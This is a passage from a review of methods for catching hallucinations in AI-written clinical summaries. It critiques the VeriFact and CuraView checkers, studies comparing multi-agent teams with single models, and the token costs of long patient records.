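To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labeled 13,290 statements from hospital-course summaries of 100 MIMIC patients, with three clinicians for each statement. The labeling took 1,618 hours, or almost two and a half minutes per judgment. VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined labels up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time.

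Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. The comparison favors the software, though, because the combined labels came from a majority vote and a further review, which remove many individual mistakes. A fairer test would also measure each clinician against combined labels that the clinician did not help produce.

Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how many hallucinations a checker catches. If 90% of claims are true, a checker that accepts everything agrees with the correct labels 90% of the time. Clinicians also found unsupported claims hard to identify. Among statements that at least one of them had marked "not supported", agreement was only 31% to 34%. Selecting statements this way guarantees some disagreement, but agreement was still close to zero after correction for chance.

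VeriFact's labels suit the penicillin question well. It should label the claim "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" as "not addressed", so the doctor would know to ask. The claim "The patient takes metformin" is harder to check because the checker would find three lists that support it and one note that contradicts it. It would have to determine which source is right, just as the first model did.

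### Planted errors and natural ones

*CuraView* tested its checker on artificial errors. A language model rewrote sentences in discharge summaries, for example by changing a dose of aspirin from 81 mg to 325 mg. The checker then compared each sentence with a graph of the patient's diagnoses, drugs and test results. On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, it caught 90.9% of the planted contradictions, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were correct. It caught 83.5% of contradictions and invented facts combined.

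Most of this performance came from training. The checker, Qwen3-14B, caught only 43.0% of the contradictions before the researchers trained it on similar planted errors. The trained checker might therefore do worse on natural errors, which may look different from the planted ones. The graph seems to have added little by itself. On the closest comparable measure, a larger model, Qwen3-Plus, had an F1 score of 0.658 with the graph and 0.639 with ordinary text search.

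False alarms would also be more of a problem in practice, because natural errors are rarer than planted ones. By default, the software that plants the errors rewrites 40% of sentences. Suppose a checker catches 90.9% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct sentences. In 1,000 sentences with 400 errors, it would raise about 364 correct flags and 60 false ones. At the 1.47% error rate that Asgari's team found in consultation notes, it would raise about 13 correct flags and 99 false ones. With over seven false flags for every correct one, a doctor might soon stop reading the flags.

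### Three kinds of team

A team of models adds checking before the answer is final. Jang and colleagues compared one model working alone with three kinds of team, in which every member was a copy of the same model:

- In the panel, three specialists answer separately, and a moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them support.
- In the debate, three models read each other's answers over two rounds, and another model call decides.
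- In the hierarchy, three models propose answers, three more improve on them, and a final one combines the results.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and the very small Llama-3.2-3B. The three tasks, with 200 items each, were answering medical exam questions, answering EHRNoteQA questions about discharge summaries, and finding unsupported statements in patient summaries. They measured hallucination in the written reasoning as well as the accuracy of the answer, because a doctor may act on either.

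Three teams, four models and three tasks give 36 comparisons with a single model. The team scored better on the task in 23 of them. Hallucination changed clearly in only 12, falling in four and rising in eight. All four decreases were for GPT-5.4-mini, and the eight increases were across the other three models. With this many comparisons, one or two would probably look clear by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

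The table shows the percentage of claims that the judge marked as hallucinated for the models at the two extremes. On patient records, only contradictions count as hallucinations.

| Model and task | Alone | Panel | Debate | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, exam questions | 15.3 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, patient records | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, exam questions | 29.7 | 32.6 | 35.1 | 32.5 |
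| Llama-3.2-3B, patient records | 14.2 | 13.9 | 15.2 | 14.6 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of team, and increasing each team from three members to seven made almost no difference. A better task score did not necessarily mean fewer hallucinations, so a hospital that tested a team only on its final answers could miss an increase in unsupported reasoning.

### Changing the model that decides

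Jang's team tested which position in the hierarchy matters by saving its proposals and changing only the model that combines them. The table shows the percentage of claims that contradicted the patient's discharge summaries.

| Proposals from | GPT-5.4-mini decides | DeepSeek decides | Qwen decides | Llama decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
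| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 12.9 |

The rate for Llama's proposals fell from 12.9% to 3.0% when GPT-5.4-mini made the decision. But Llama also did well when it combined proposals from GPT-5.4-mini. The rate was high only when weak models filled both roles.

These mixed teams did about as well as GPT-5.4-mini alone. The deciding model receives the patient's notes along with the proposals, so a strong model can largely answer from the notes, and a weak model can copy good proposals. A hospital that already has the stronger model would gain little by adding weaker ones.

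### Showing a model its errors

In every team, a model revises text written by copies of itself. To test revision separately, Jang and colleagues gave each model a list of the errors the judge had found in its earlier answer and had it answer again.

GPT-5.4-mini cut its factual contradictions by 53% and its contradictions of the patient's notes by 22%. DeepSeek improved by 16% to 31% on the three common types of error, and Qwen improved clearly only on factual contradictions. Llama did not improve measurably on any type. On the patient records, the number of pairs of claims in its answers that contradicted each other rose from 17 to 25.

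The models that gained most from correction also did best in teams, which suggests that teams work only when their members can revise well, though four models are weak evidence for this. The test also made correction easier than it would be in a hospital. For a factual contradiction, the list included the reference passage that the claim contradicted, so the model did not have to recall the right information. And because only answers with errors went back to the models, some of those errors might have disappeared on any second attempt. In Med-HEAL, where models had to find their own errors, self-critique brought only modest gains.

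None of these experiments used a very long record. The researchers limited each model's input to 8,192 tokens and cut the oldest text from longer inputs. They also turned reasoning modes off. A current reasoning model with a record of 100,000 tokens might behave differently, both alone and in a team of models.

### The case for teams

Some evidence favors teams on difficult diagnoses. *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes* (Lee, Wang and Yang, 2025) tested Llama-3-70B on 420 intensive-care notes with the doctor's assessment and plan removed. The model had to decide from the symptoms and measurements whether each patient had heart failure, acute kidney injury or sepsis. The study compared one model given a chain-of-thought prompt with a team in which a manager chose five specialists, who voted and then debated until at least four agreed.

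The team's average F1 score was 0.502, compared with 0.493 for the single model. The team found 99 of the 129 sepsis cases, three more than the single model, but raised four more false alarms. According to the published counts, the team made 900 correct decisions out of 1,260 and the single model made 894, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The transcripts show how discussion can help. In one case, a patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, had risen from 1.3 to 1.4, and the single model diagnosed acute kidney injury. In the team, the internal medicine specialist pointed out that the rise was too small to meet the criteria, and the kidney specialist changed its vote. But in another case, creatinine was falling, and a specialist that had correctly ruled out kidney injury switched to the majority view.

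Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, make a stronger case. They selected 862 exam questions that fewer than half of the models they tested answered correctly. A team of o3-mini models using a method called MDAgents scored highest, at 35.2%, compared with 27.8% for o3-mini with a plain prompt. The table shows average accuracy for two team methods and three ways of using a single model.

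| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 19.7 | 26.2 | 28.2 | 33.0 |
| Chain of thought, majority of several answers | 19.4 | 25.9 | 26.3 | 32.3 |
| One model taking several roles | 20.0 | 27.9 | 29.4 | 34.5 |
| MedAgents (team) | 18.3 | 25.9 | 26.8 | 32.4 |
| MDAgents (team) | 17.2 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 35.2 |

A chain-of-thought prompt alone accounts for most of o3-mini's improvement. Of the two multi-agent teams, MDAgents beat that prompt only with o3-mini, by 2.2 points, and MedAgents never did. Having one model take several roles worked almost as well as the best team with o3-mini, and better than either team with the other three models. The questions averaged 147 tokens and did not come from patient records, so they test medical reasoning rather than finding a fact in a long file.

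### Equal computation and the cost of long records

A multi-agent system makes several model calls for each answer, so a fair comparison would allow a single model the same computation. Neither Jang's team nor Lee and colleagues did this. Lee's system made at least seven calls per decision, two to choose the specialists and five for their first votes, while the single model made one. The system averaged barely more than one round, so most decisions came from a vote without debate. Five independent answers from the same model might have done as well.

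Jang and colleagues cite 2026 work by Tran and Kiela in which a single model recovered much of the advantage of debate once it could produce a similar number of answers. The results from Shao and colleagues are less clear. Taking the majority of several answers did not improve on one chain-of-thought answer, so extra attempts alone can't explain the gain from the o3-mini team. GPT-4o with team methods and similar techniques cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as o3-mini with a plain prompt, for similar accuracy.

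Token use would grow with the length of the record. If all seven calls in a hierarchy included a record of 120,000 tokens, one question would use 840,000 input tokens. A system could instead divide the record among its models, but then one model might receive the kidney clinic's decision and another the later medication lists. The model that combined their outputs would get the right answer only if the first model's output included the clinic's decision to stop metformin.
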